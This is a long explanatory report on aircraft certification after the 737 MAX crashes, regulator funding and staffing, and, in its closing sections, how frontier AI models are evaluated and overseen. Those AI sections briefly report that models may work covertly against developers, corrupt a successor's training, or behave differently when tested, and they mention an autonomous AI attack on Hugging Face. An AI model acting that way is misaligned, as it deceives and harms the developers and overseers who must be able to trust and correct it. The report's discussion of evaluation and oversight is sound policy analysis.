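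Boeing's probability calculation was also questionable. It treated one kind of MCAS failure as hazardous, which meant that the failure could occur no more than once in ten million flight hours. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the system failing by a one-in-a-thousand probability that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions:

**probability of system failure × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000**

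By this calculation, the system could fail once in 10,000 hours and still pass. The review team thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for relaxing a reliability target. Without that figure, Boeing would have found it much harder to justify relying on a single sensor.

### What the FAA knew

Some people at the FAA knew about MCAS, but few seem to have understood the final version. Boeing didn't submit certification documents describing the changes to the software, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the changes, but key certification engineers said they did not.

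Boeing's certification plans and preliminary safety assessment still described MCAS without its low-speed function. Other details were scattered among revised documents from the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, while the assumptions behind it remained in internal company documents. The summary arrived at about the time the FAA was authorising official flight tests, too late for the agency's engineers to influence the design.

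Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the draft operating manual for pilots, so the FAA board that decided how much training pilots would need was not fully aware of the system. Boeing did not assess MCAS against the rule on equipment that pilots use, either. Doing so might have led someone to examine the four-second assumption.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which Boeing's unit members knew important safety information but did not pass it on, because no rule required them to. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. This makes the failure more worrying, because following the process more closely might not have prevented it.

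FAA certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash, when some of them first saw a full picture of how it worked (Insurance Journal, 2020). They never finalised that review, according to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). The FAA had meanwhile ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser, and the MAX kept flying until after the second crash.

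### The findings it handed over

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX project's 87 certification tasks (32 per cent) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87 per cent). The work it first retained and later delegated included the safety documents for MCAS.

Releasing work as a project goes on can be sensible, because engineers often keep a finding only until they understand the system. But MCAS had become more powerful in the meantime, and an engineer who knew only the original version could reasonably have thought the remaining work was routine.

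The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The team thought the agency's technical staff would have required an issue paper on this new use of the stabiliser if they had known the details. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the control column.

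This seems likely, but it depends on the FAA engineers having the right description of the system. On the 787's batteries, they kept the critical documents and still missed the unstated assumption. If they had kept the MCAS documents without learning about the low-speed version, they might have approved an out-of-date analysis themselves. The team also noted that MCAS should have counted as novel because it differed in important ways from the earlier form Boeing had used on a military tanker. The team could not tell how the FAA chose which items its own staff would see.

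### The claim that Boeing certified 96 per cent of its own work

Critics of the FAA often say that Boeing certified 96 per cent of its own work. The figure appears to come from a July 2019 *New York Times* article, which attributed it to an unnamed agency official and applied it to 2018, the year after the FAA approved the MAX.

Better-documented figures are similar but measure different things.

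| Share | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About 90% | Design decisions that one manufacturer approved on its own aircraft, reported in 2015 |
| About 94% | Certification activities that four US manufacturers approved on their own aircraft in 2018 |
| 87% | Tasks on the 737 MAX that the FAA had delegated by November 2016 |

The Inspector General published the first two estimates. POGO's *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing* quotes the earlier one, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes the later one, which relies on FAA data. AVweb's *FAA Doesnt Do Most Aircraft Certification Work* attributes another estimate, of more than 90 per cent, to the Government Accountability Office.

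All these percentages count items on a list, not engineers' hours or risk, so a routine seat-belt check could count as much as the safety assessment of a flight-control system. An agency could delegate 96 per cent of its findings and still examine everything dangerous, or delegate only half, including the most dangerous items. For MCAS, the FAA's release of those particular documents mattered more than whether it released 79 tasks or, say, 60.

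Saying that Boeing "certified" the MAX can mislead, because the FAA itself issued the type certificate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not regard extensive delegation as unsafe in itself, provided that the agency was adequately involved and kept up its oversight. But it found that the FAA knew too little about the MAX's MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate.

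### The FAA engineers who oversaw Boeing

The FAA supervised Boeing through a dedicated office in Seattle. Investigators counted its staff at different times and in slightly different ways.

| Source | FAA staff | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019 | 45 | 24 engineers, 6 of them senior |
| Inspector General, 2020 | 42 | 23 engineers and 3 inspectors, plus project managers |
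| Inspector General, 2021, as reported by Gates | 47 | 25 engineers and technical project managers |

Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, or more than 60 for each FAA engineer in the office. The FAA engineers supervised the unit and made the findings that the FAA had kept for itself. Only two technical staff worked on each Boeing programme, and some were new engineers with little certification experience. Senior engineers may have had to spend part of their time training them.

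Two people cannot know the structures, electrical systems, software and human factors of an airliner equally well. They could call on specialists elsewhere in the FAA, but the agency had very few human-factors experts on its certification staff. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that staff shortages may have reduced the number of FAA specialists involved in the MAX. It recommended that the FAA employ enough experienced engineers that its decisions about what to retain rather than delegate would not depend on who was available.

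The FAA had received warnings. In February 2017, a month before it approved the MAX, three unions representing its employees complained that the Seattle office was focused on meeting Boeing's certification needs and devoted few resources to oversight. They also objected to a planned reorganisation that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent. Unions have an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but the Inspector General had also found in 2015 that the FAA had no adequate method for deciding how many people it needed to oversee delegated work.

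In a November 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of Boeing's unit members said they had experienced undue pressure. A member with a technical question had to try to settle it inside Boeing before approaching the FAA, and had to submit a summary of any conversation with the agency's engineers. According to the Insurance Journal, none of the problems the Inspector General had identified in Boeing's unit at that time related directly to the MAX. There is therefore less evidence that pressure caused the MCAS error than that poor communication did.

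Many FAA employees later shared these concerns. In a draft survey report from February 2020, 54 per cent of respondents in the Aircraft Certification Service said the FAA did not delegate work appropriately, and 56 per cent thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

### Whether a new type certificate would have helped

Boeing certified the MAX as a change to an existing design, so it did not have to show that the whole aircraft met the latest rules. A range of experts consistently told a committee set up by the Secretary of Transportation that a new type certificate would not have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this "utterly incorrect", because the company had avoided some modern safety features, including newer systems for alerting the crew.

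The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought a new certificate might have helped. It believed Boeing's engineers focused on limiting how MCAS affected parts of the aircraft that the FAA had already approved, so they treated MCAS as a small addition and did not look closely enough at how a malfunction would affect other systems and the pilots.

A new certificate would probably have made little difference if Boeing had submitted the same incomplete description of MCAS. But a company that must justify its whole aircraft has more chances to notice how one system affects another. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the rules for changed designs worked well for separate changes but poorly for their combined effects. It recommended that the FAA assess how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector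 General made a similar recommendation, one of 14, in 2021 and still lists it as open.

### The 2020 Act

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Its limits on delegation and its disclosure rules are closely tied to what went wrong with MCAS.

Because Boeing had classified an MCAS failure as hazardous, the reforms would have required the FAA to validate the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds before delegating the safety assessment. However, that assumption followed the FAA's own guidance, so an engineer short of time could have checked only that the two agreed and then delegated the assessment. Validation is useful only if the FAA tests such assumptions against evidence about ordinary pilots, and has enough human-factors specialists to do so.

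Boeing would also have to disclose MCAS, because the system moved the aircraft's nose without a command from the crew, and report its extension to low speeds as a material change. This requirement is probably the strongest of the new safeguards, because it gives the FAA a description of the function in one place. However, the people who read the disclosure may not be the ones who make or delegate the finding.

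The Act also banned interference with unit members. Boeing's 39 per cent figure is a baseline for judging whether the ban works, but only if later surveys include the same question and employees trust that their answers are anonymous.

The Act also authorised extra money to recruit and keep engineers, human-factors specialists and other technical experts. Congress has to appropriate such money separately, and the FAA must still find people with the right experience.

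The FAA was also still subject to an earlier law that favored more delegation. Passed in October 2018, the month of the Lion Air crash, it directed the agency to remove unnecessary limits on what companies with delegated authority could do. Three years later, FAA Administrator Dickson (2021) wrote to Congress that the agency was developing guidance for its staff on how to "delegate fully". The two laws are compatible if the FAA delegates routine work and concentrates on the rest. But an engineer who wants to keep a doubtful item for FAA review has to justify that decision under both laws.

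### The 2024 expert panel

The 2020 Act also required an independent review of companies with delegated authority to design and build airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. The Section 103 Expert Panel began work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, examined seven surveys, conducted over 250 interviews, and met employees at six company sites. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

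The panel found that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees saw the company's safety culture differently. Some employees doubted that they could report a problem without retaliation. Boeing's written procedures for managing safety followed international standards, but they were complicated and changed constantly, and many employees did not understand their role in them. Almost five years after the second MAX crash, the panel also thought Boeing gave too little weight to human factors and to pilots' views when designing aircraft.

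Interviews and surveys are good evidence of whether people understand a procedure or feel able to object, but much weaker evidence of how often unit members make technical mistakes. An employee can approve a bad analysis whether or not they are happy with the safety culture.

The panel directed 44 of its recommendations to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA accepted all 53 that September in an update to *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) and said it was tracking the completion of each.

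### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The plug filled an unused exit. NTSB investigators found that four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to allow a repair and not put the bolts back.

This was a manufacturing failure that better design reviews would not have prevented, because the approved design included the bolts and the aircraft did not match it. The flaw in MCAS was in the approved design itself. Both crashed aircraft had the software the FAA had approved, so better factory inspections would not have found the flaw.

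The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged the FAA's supervision of Boeing's factories ineffective. FAA policy required 18 audits a year across Boeing and its suppliers, plus a more thorough audit of the quality system every two years, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024). The FAA exceeded this minimum between 2021 and 2023, but the Inspector General considered the policy inadequate for such a large manufacturer. The FAA had also not assessed whether Boeing's safety management system worked.

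Delegation does not explain the missing bolts either. Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* that the FAA withdrew Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The Alaska aircraft was about ten weeks old at the time of the accident, so the FAA itself would have issued its certificate. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) links the loss of authority to the door-plug accident, but the FAA had taken over issuing the certificates before it happened. The FAA capped production of the MAX after the accident.

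Federal inspectors could easily have overlooked the missing bolts too. By the time an aircraft is ready for its certificate, the cabin lining covers the place where the bolts should be. An inspector at that stage depends on the factory's records to show that workers have closed whatever they opened.

### Boeing and the FAA in alternate weeks

In September 2025 the FAA gave Boeing back part of its authority to issue airworthiness certificates, covering some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing's unit and FAA inspectors issued the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA compared the results over eight months and reported "comparable production quality findings". It restored Boeing's full authority from 20 July 2026.

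The comparison's basic design was good because both groups of inspectors saw aircraft from the same factories, built by the same workers with parts from the same suppliers. Any change in quality over the eight months would have affected both groups about equally. Comparing Boeing's results from one year with the FAA's from another would have been much less informative. If Boeing's unit had routinely overlooked ordinary defects that the FAA's inspectors reported, the difference should have shown up.

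But Boeing's employees knew that the FAA would compare their work with its own and that the company's authority depended on the outcome, so they had every reason to be careful. They may behave differently after several years of full authority, when a late delivery is costing the company money. The FAA's announcement, as Walsh and Claims Journal reported it, also gave no number of aircraft or defects, so outsiders cannot judge how close the "comparable" results were.

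Eight months is also too short to compare rare but dangerous errors. Suppose each side certified 250 aircraft, and Boeing's unit tended to pass one aircraft in 500 with a dangerous defect, while the FAA's inspectors passed none. There would still be about a 61 per cent chance that all of Boeing's 250 aircraft were free of such defects:

**(499/500)<sup>250</sup> ≈ 0.61**

In that case, the two sides would look equally good even though one was clearly worse.

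The comparison is also irrelevant to whether Boeing should make findings about designs. In 2018, inspectors could have checked every new MAX perfectly against the approved design without discovering that MCAS was dangerous.

Restoring Boeing's authority was still a reasonable decision. The door-plug accident had shown that a plane could have serious defects despite an FAA certificate, and inspectors who spend less time on final paperwork can spend more on the factory floor. The FAA said it would continue its inspections and audits and try to identify risks earlier in production, when parts such as the door-plug bolts are still visible.

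The FAA could learn more by occasionally having its inspectors and Boeing's unit inspect the same aircraft without seeing each other's results. Suppose each group found 40 defects, 20 of them the same. The FAA's inspectors would have found half of the defects that Boeing's unit found. If they were equally good at finding the rest, their 40 would be half of the total, so the aircraft would have about 80 defects. Together, the two groups would have found 60 defects and missed about 20. The true number missed would be higher if some defects were hard for anyone to see, such as missing bolts behind a finished cabin wall.

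## Funding, and how Europe and Britain staff the same work

If the FAA had two groups of inspectors check the same aircraft, it would have to meet the extra cost mainly from public money. Congress sets the agency's budget each year, and American manufacturers do not normally pay for the hours FAA engineers spend on their designs. In Europe, EASA charges applicants for certification and uses a smaller EU subsidy for work such as writing rules. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) also charges the companies it regulates, but has fewer of them to share the cost.

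### What European applicants pay

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2347* (2025) sets the current European fees, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A company seeking a type certificate for an aircraft of more than 150 tonnes pays €2,885,540 for the first year, then the same rate, charged by the day, until EASA finishes. The annual rate is €2,377,030 for an aircraft of 55 to 150 tonnes, such as a Boeing 737 MAX, and €7,440 for the lightest aeroplanes. The company pays separately for EASA to approve and monitor its design organisation. Monitoring an organisation with more than 7,000 people working on design costs about €4 million a year.

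EASA charges for some other work by the hour, at €347. This includes certifying electric engines and the new vertical take-off aircraft that companies are developing as air taxis. At that rate, the flat fee for the heaviest airliners covers about 8,316 hours a year:

**€2,885,540 ÷ €347 ≈ 8,316 hours**

EASA counts 1,600 recorded hours as one full-time member of staff, so the fee pays for about 5.2 people. If a novel airliner needed eight people, and the hourly rate reflects EASA's real costs, the agency would lose about €1.56 million a year on the project. Under a flat fee, extra questions don't raise the applicant's bill, but the agency saves money by not asking them. The regulation reduces this problem by allowing EASA to charge more when a task needs unusual numbers or kinds of staff. Hourly charges let the agency recover the cost of a longer review, but give the applicant a reason to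 dispute the extra hours.

EASA did lose money on reviewing designs under the previous fees, as its accounts in EASA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report (CAAR) 2024* (2025) show.

| EASA in 2024 | Certifying products | Approving organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €68.2 million | €71.2 million |
| Cost | €85.1 million | €57.9 million |
| Result | €16.9 million loss | €13.2 million surplus |
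| Staff time, as full-time equivalents | 252 | 122 |

Fees covered about 80 per cent of EASA's costs for certifying products. The agency made up most of the shortfall with its surplus from approving organisations, and took the rest from its reserve. It therefore had a financial reason to spend less time on products and more on organisations. Staff time on organisations grew by 18 per cent that year, against 9 per cent for products. But some of that gap may be because EASA had also taken over responsibility for two more airlines and a training organisation from national authorities.

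A study group on EASA's finances recommended raising fees until they covered all the costs, according to *EASA feedback on Fees and Charges 2026*, a notice from the airline trade association ERA. EASA's *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) puts fee income at €171.3 million, 22 per cent more than in the 2025 budget. That is about two-thirds of the €259.1 million budget, and the EU subsidy of €45.2 million is about 17 per cent. The budget total includes €37.6 million of budgetary corrections, which appear to be mainly surplus fees from earlier years. Without them, fees make up about 77 per cent of the year's revenue.

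### Hiring, speed and independence

EASA charges applicants, but it cannot hire as many experts as they are willing to pay for because the EU budget also limits its number of posts. In 2026 the budget raised the main limit only from 685 to 700, or about 2 per cent. The number of professional posts grew by 16, all in the two lowest grades. EASA therefore has room to recruit people at the start of their careers, who cost less but need training, while the FAA relies on people in mid-career.

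At the end of 2024, EASA had filled 666 of its 683 posts, or 97.5 per cent. In fiscal 2025, the FAA hired fewer than half the engineers it had planned to. Fees may have helped EASA, because it does not have to wait for a national legislature to fund each salary, but the two agencies also differ in pay, location and politics, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of funding.

Fee income can also fall just when an agency needs to keep its specialists. If manufacturers postpone new aircraft, EASA receives fewer application fees, although it will need the same engineers when the projects resume. Annual fees from existing certificate holders and a reserve soften the drop. The reserve stood at €56.1 million at the end of 2024, or about five months of fee income. Public funding gives the FAA an advantage here, because the agency can in principle pay an expert to study a technology for years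 before anyone applies to certify it, provided that Congress agrees.

Under the 2025 regulation, EASA may delay starting on an application if an exceptional, temporary rise in work coincides with a fall in its capacity. It must consider how relevant the application is to safety, give the company its reasons and, where possible, estimate when work will start. The fee begins only when work does. Delaying applications is better than accepting every project and reading less of each one. If EASA kept a public count of these delays, outsiders could also see a shortage that the FAA's method, based on past hours, can hide.

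Paying certification fees does not guarantee a quick approval. EASA took five years to certify the Airbus A321XLR, a longer-range version of an existing airliner, though Airbus's own design work and tests must have taken much of that time.

The usual worry about fees is that an agency will hesitate to refuse certification to the companies that pay its salaries. EASA has some protection because a rejected applicant still owes fees for the time that has passed and cannot take its airliner to a more lenient agency within the EU. Pressure can come from governments instead. The European Commission wants fees that do not endanger the competitiveness of European industry, and the chair of EASA's board has urged the agency to support that competitiveness by helping to bring innovative technology into use.

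The FAA faced the same worry about independence, even though public money rather than Boeing paid for its engineers' time. Its employees' unions thought the Seattle office was too focused on Boeing's needs. How managers respond when a manufacturer complains about a delay probably matters more to independence than who pays for the review.

### Who does the work in Europe

About 270 of EASA's roughly 820 staff work in its Certification Directorate, according to EASA (2026). The directorate certifies European aircraft designs and checks designs that foreign agencies have already approved. EASA divides most of the directorate by product, with departments for large aeroplanes, for general aviation and helicopters, and for new forms of air transport. The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service is about five times as large, but many of its people oversee factories and designees or write rules, so the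 two totals are not directly comparable.

EASA also buys expertise from national aviation authorities and accredited outside bodies. Its outsourcing budget for 2026 was €26 million, spread over about 3,500 contracts averaging about €7,400 each. In June the board added up to €3.5 million from the fee reserve because applications in some fields had exceeded expectations and travel costs were rising (EASA, 2026). These small contracts let EASA use a specialist for a few days without creating a permanent post, but it learns the final hours and cost only at the end of the year.

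Most of this outside help goes into supervising companies. In 2024 EASA spent €16 million on it for organisation approvals, 28 per cent of the cost of that work, and €6.2 million for product certification, 7 per cent of the cost. EASA's own staff therefore make most of the judgements about designs, and they can apply what they learn from one aircraft to the next.

### Rebuilding the work in Britain

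Britain left EASA on 31 December 2020. By then the CAA had relied on the European agency to approve designs for almost two decades, according to Osborne's *UK Regulator Rebuilds State Of Design Capacity Post-Brexit*. The CAA had to resume Britain's duties as a *state of design*, the country responsible under international rules for aircraft and parts designed by its companies. It had to approve new designs and changes, and deal with safety problems in designs already in service.

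The CAA said in 2020 that it was ready to take over all of EASA's responsibilities. Aerospace Testing International's *UK Civil Aviation Authority ready to take over from EASA after Brexit* (2020) reported that the British aerospace industry doubted this. Osborne later wrote that the CAA had rebuilt its ability to approve designs, but the CAA kept recruiting. In a February 2025 job notice, *Design and Certification Specialist*, it wrote that it was "continuing to expand" its team for both traditional and innovative aircraft.

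More than a year later, the UK CAA's job advertisement *Design & Certification Specialist* invited applications until 31 July 2026 from experts in airborne electronic hardware or in methods for preventing design errors. The successful candidate would help with "establishing and delivering" Britain's state-of-design duties. Five and a half years after leaving EASA, the CAA still described part of this work as yet to be established. An agency can take over the legal power to approve a design in a day and write its procedures within months, but finding an experienced person for every discipline takes much longer.

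The CAA offered its specialists extra pay to compete with other employers. Under the 2025 notice, their market supplement would rise by £8,240 once they completed training and probation. But the CAA also narrowed its choice of candidates by requiring security clearance and not offering visa sponsorship for the 2026 post, while EASA recruits from all over Europe.

Companies pay these costs through the UK CAA's charges. The CAA must recover the full cost of its services, may not make a profit beyond targets set by the government, and must consult those who pay before changing its prices. Its consultation on charges for 2026/27 received 75 responses (UK CAA, 2026).

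Balloon fees show how much charges can differ between the UK CAA and EASA. Under an earlier scheme, the CAA charged £9,039 to begin reviewing a new balloon design, then billed extra hours up to a limit of £61,766 a year. EASA now charges a flat €10,360 a year. The figures come from different years, and few balloon makers may have reached the British limit. Still, a smaller agency has to spread the cost of keeping specialists over fewer applications, and hourly billing exposes a small company to more of that cost.

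Britain continued to recognise European certificates for up to two years after it left EASA. In June 2022 the CAA adopted EASA's standards for new vertical take-off aircraft, which FutureFlight's *UK Adopts EASA's Special Conditions Approach to Certifying VTOL Aircraft* (2022) described as a turnaround in post-Brexit policy. The CAA therefore did not have to write its own standards, but it still needed engineers who could judge whether a British design met EASA's.

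Separation also created duplicate work. Maintenance staff now needed European approval to work on EU-registered aircraft and British approval to work on British ones, wherever they did the job, according to Aviation Week's *UK Bizav Still Feeling Post-Brexit Pressures Despite Increased CAA Workrate*. The two agencies also had to repair their relationship. ADS, an aerospace trade body, said contact between them had been limited during the negotiations over Britain's departure. Once the talks ended, they had to agree detailed procedures and transfer unfinished projects before simplifying how each accepted the other's approvals.

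### Accepting another agency's work

Agencies call this acceptance *validation*. When Boeing wants to sell a new airliner in Europe, the FAA approves the design first, and EASA then decides whether to issue its own certificate. Under an agreement with the United States, EASA can concentrate on matters such as new technology and differences between the two sets of rules, and rely on the FAA for much of the rest. If it had to repeat the whole review, it would need almost as many engineers for American aircraft as for European ones.

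Suppose three countries each have a manufacturer that designs one airliner every ten years. A full review takes 100 engineer-years, and a validation takes 20. If every country fully reviewed all three aircraft, each would need 300 engineer-years per decade. With validation, each needs 140:

**100 + 20 + 20 = 140**

A fourth country that buys all three aircraft but designs none needs only 60 engineer-years, down from 300. Its agency still needs people who understand structures, software, engines and human factors. Validation therefore reduces the number of experts a country needs much more than the range of skills they must cover.

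European fees give a rough idea of the savings. The holder of a European certificate for one of the heaviest airliners normally pays EASA €1,621,840 a year if the design is European, but €505,820 if it is foreign. The fee covers oversight after approval, not the original validation, and the gap is consistent with EASA leaving about two-thirds of that oversight to the foreign agency.

These savings depend on the quality of the first review. Both countries whose airlines lost a 737 MAX had relied on the FAA's approval. A second agency could also miss the error, since EASA had validated the MAX before the accidents.

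The 737 MAX accidents made foreign agencies less willing to follow the FAA's lead. In March 2019 China, the EU, Britain and others grounded the plane before the United States did. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, but EASA waited until late January 2021, after carrying out its own review and flight tests, which took engineers away from other projects.

The agencies continued to use validation, however. EASA and the FAA signed a declaration in December 2024 to strengthen their partnership, and the European fee rules adopted a year later are still based on the assumption that EASA can rely on foreign certification work.

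If distrust doubled the effort needed for each validation in the invented example, a country with its own manufacturer would need 180 engineer-years instead of 140, an increase of 29 per cent. The country that designs no airliners would have to double its staff, from 60 engineer-years to 120, without a large domestic design industry to recruit from.

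## Who reviews advanced AI models today

A country that buys foreign airliners can rely largely on the agency that first approved the design, but governments have no such approval to rely on for frontier AI models. The main public bodies in Britain, the United States and the EU test models or enforce rules on developers without issuing anything like an aircraft type certificate. The outsiders who see the models most closely work for private organisations, and the developers choose them.

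### Public bodies in Britain, the United States and the EU

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the government's science and technology department. The government opened it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, building on a taskforce with £100 million of funding, and renamed it in February 2025. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. That year it advertised salaries of about £65,000 to £145,000 for researchers and engineers, including an allowance for technical skills on top of civil-service pay. The FAA has 728 engineers, but they cover every kind of aircraft, including those already flying, while the institute can concentrate on a few developers.

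The government gave the institute no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. It can test models only if developers agree, so a developer that disliked its findings could offer less access next time.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, also began as an AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024, while the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service had a budget of about $350 million in 2026. CAISI also reviews models by agreement with their developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic promised it access to new models. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both the American and British institutes.

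These arrangements had critics by the spring of 2026. One issue of Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, was titled *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The same issue reported that CAISI was about to get a new director, Chris Fall.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the three. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists. Only some of them work on frontier models, because the office also promotes the use of AI and helps apply the rest of the EU's AI law.

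Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

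Even so, a developer can release a model without the office's approval, whereas a manufacturer cannot put an airliner into service until the FAA approves it. The office has to find a problem before it can act, so its effectiveness depends heavily on how many of its staff can recognise a dangerous model.

### American practice since June 2026

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a legal publication, recounted these events in October 2026 in *The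 Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

The phrase "de facto licensing" is reasonable. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best models for 19 days has good reason to treat a government request as an order, even if the framework is formally voluntary.

But the system is less predictable than aircraft approval, where the agency and the applicant agree on the rules and tests in advance. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on its AI framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model must pass, who examines it or how many people do the work. Export controls are also an awkward tool because they govern who may receive a product and don't set a safety standard.

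### The limits of testing a finished model

Thirty days with a model may also be too short and come too late. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, described a quick test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release. METR's staff gave the model 38 of their hardest software tasks through an API, which lets outside software send it requests. It solved some that no public model they had tried could solve. They did not have enough hard tasks to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

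METR had run out of sufficiently difficult tests for Mythos 5, so it needed evidence from the developer, Anthropic, to interpret its results. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends in earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

Developers have sometimes let outsiders test models before training is finished. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) since the launch of GPT-4. Outside teams use their own methods, and the subjects they examined for GPT-5 included deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that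 until recently outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

Apollo, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, gives several reasons why this is inadequate. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do serious damage in that time, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by sending requests to the model. And models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

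Apollo Research's main example is a 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, and Apollo argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it. If that is right, the American framework has a gap that more government testers could not fill, because its 30-day window before release opens after much of the risky internal use has happened. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it hopes to do this kind of embedded work itself, but the point about timing holds whoever does the work.

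### METR's access at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to an AI company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier company to accept a team of embedded evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training as well as finished models.

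Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team of evaluators, from METR, on 15 October. The company reasoned that it could not publish some safety-relevant information because it could help malicious users or competitors, but that outsiders could read it and report their conclusions. It wants evaluators who understand how tests can mislead, hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

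Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it also decides which information falls into those categories. Anthropic has compared the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for a public authority that the bank cannot dismiss.

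The new terms improved on the previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. The reviewers saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but Anthropic could have used the veto to block a more critical review.

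#### What the access revealed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest example of what deeper access can achieve. It assesses how much faster Anthropic was improving its models now that AI helped with the research. This matters for safety because faster improvement leaves less time to examine each model.

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less certain in an unpublished version of that report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true of that number, but "about two" would have told readers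 more, and only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference.

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff saw test scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and interviewed researchers. They did not try the models themselves and had not asked to. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. In their main analysis, scores on a combined set of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

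METR also disagreed with Anthropic on substance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic set as an early warning.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. If the details really would speed up competitors, publishing them could increase the risk that the assessment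 was meant to measure. But outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction was made for that reason or to spare the company embarrassment.

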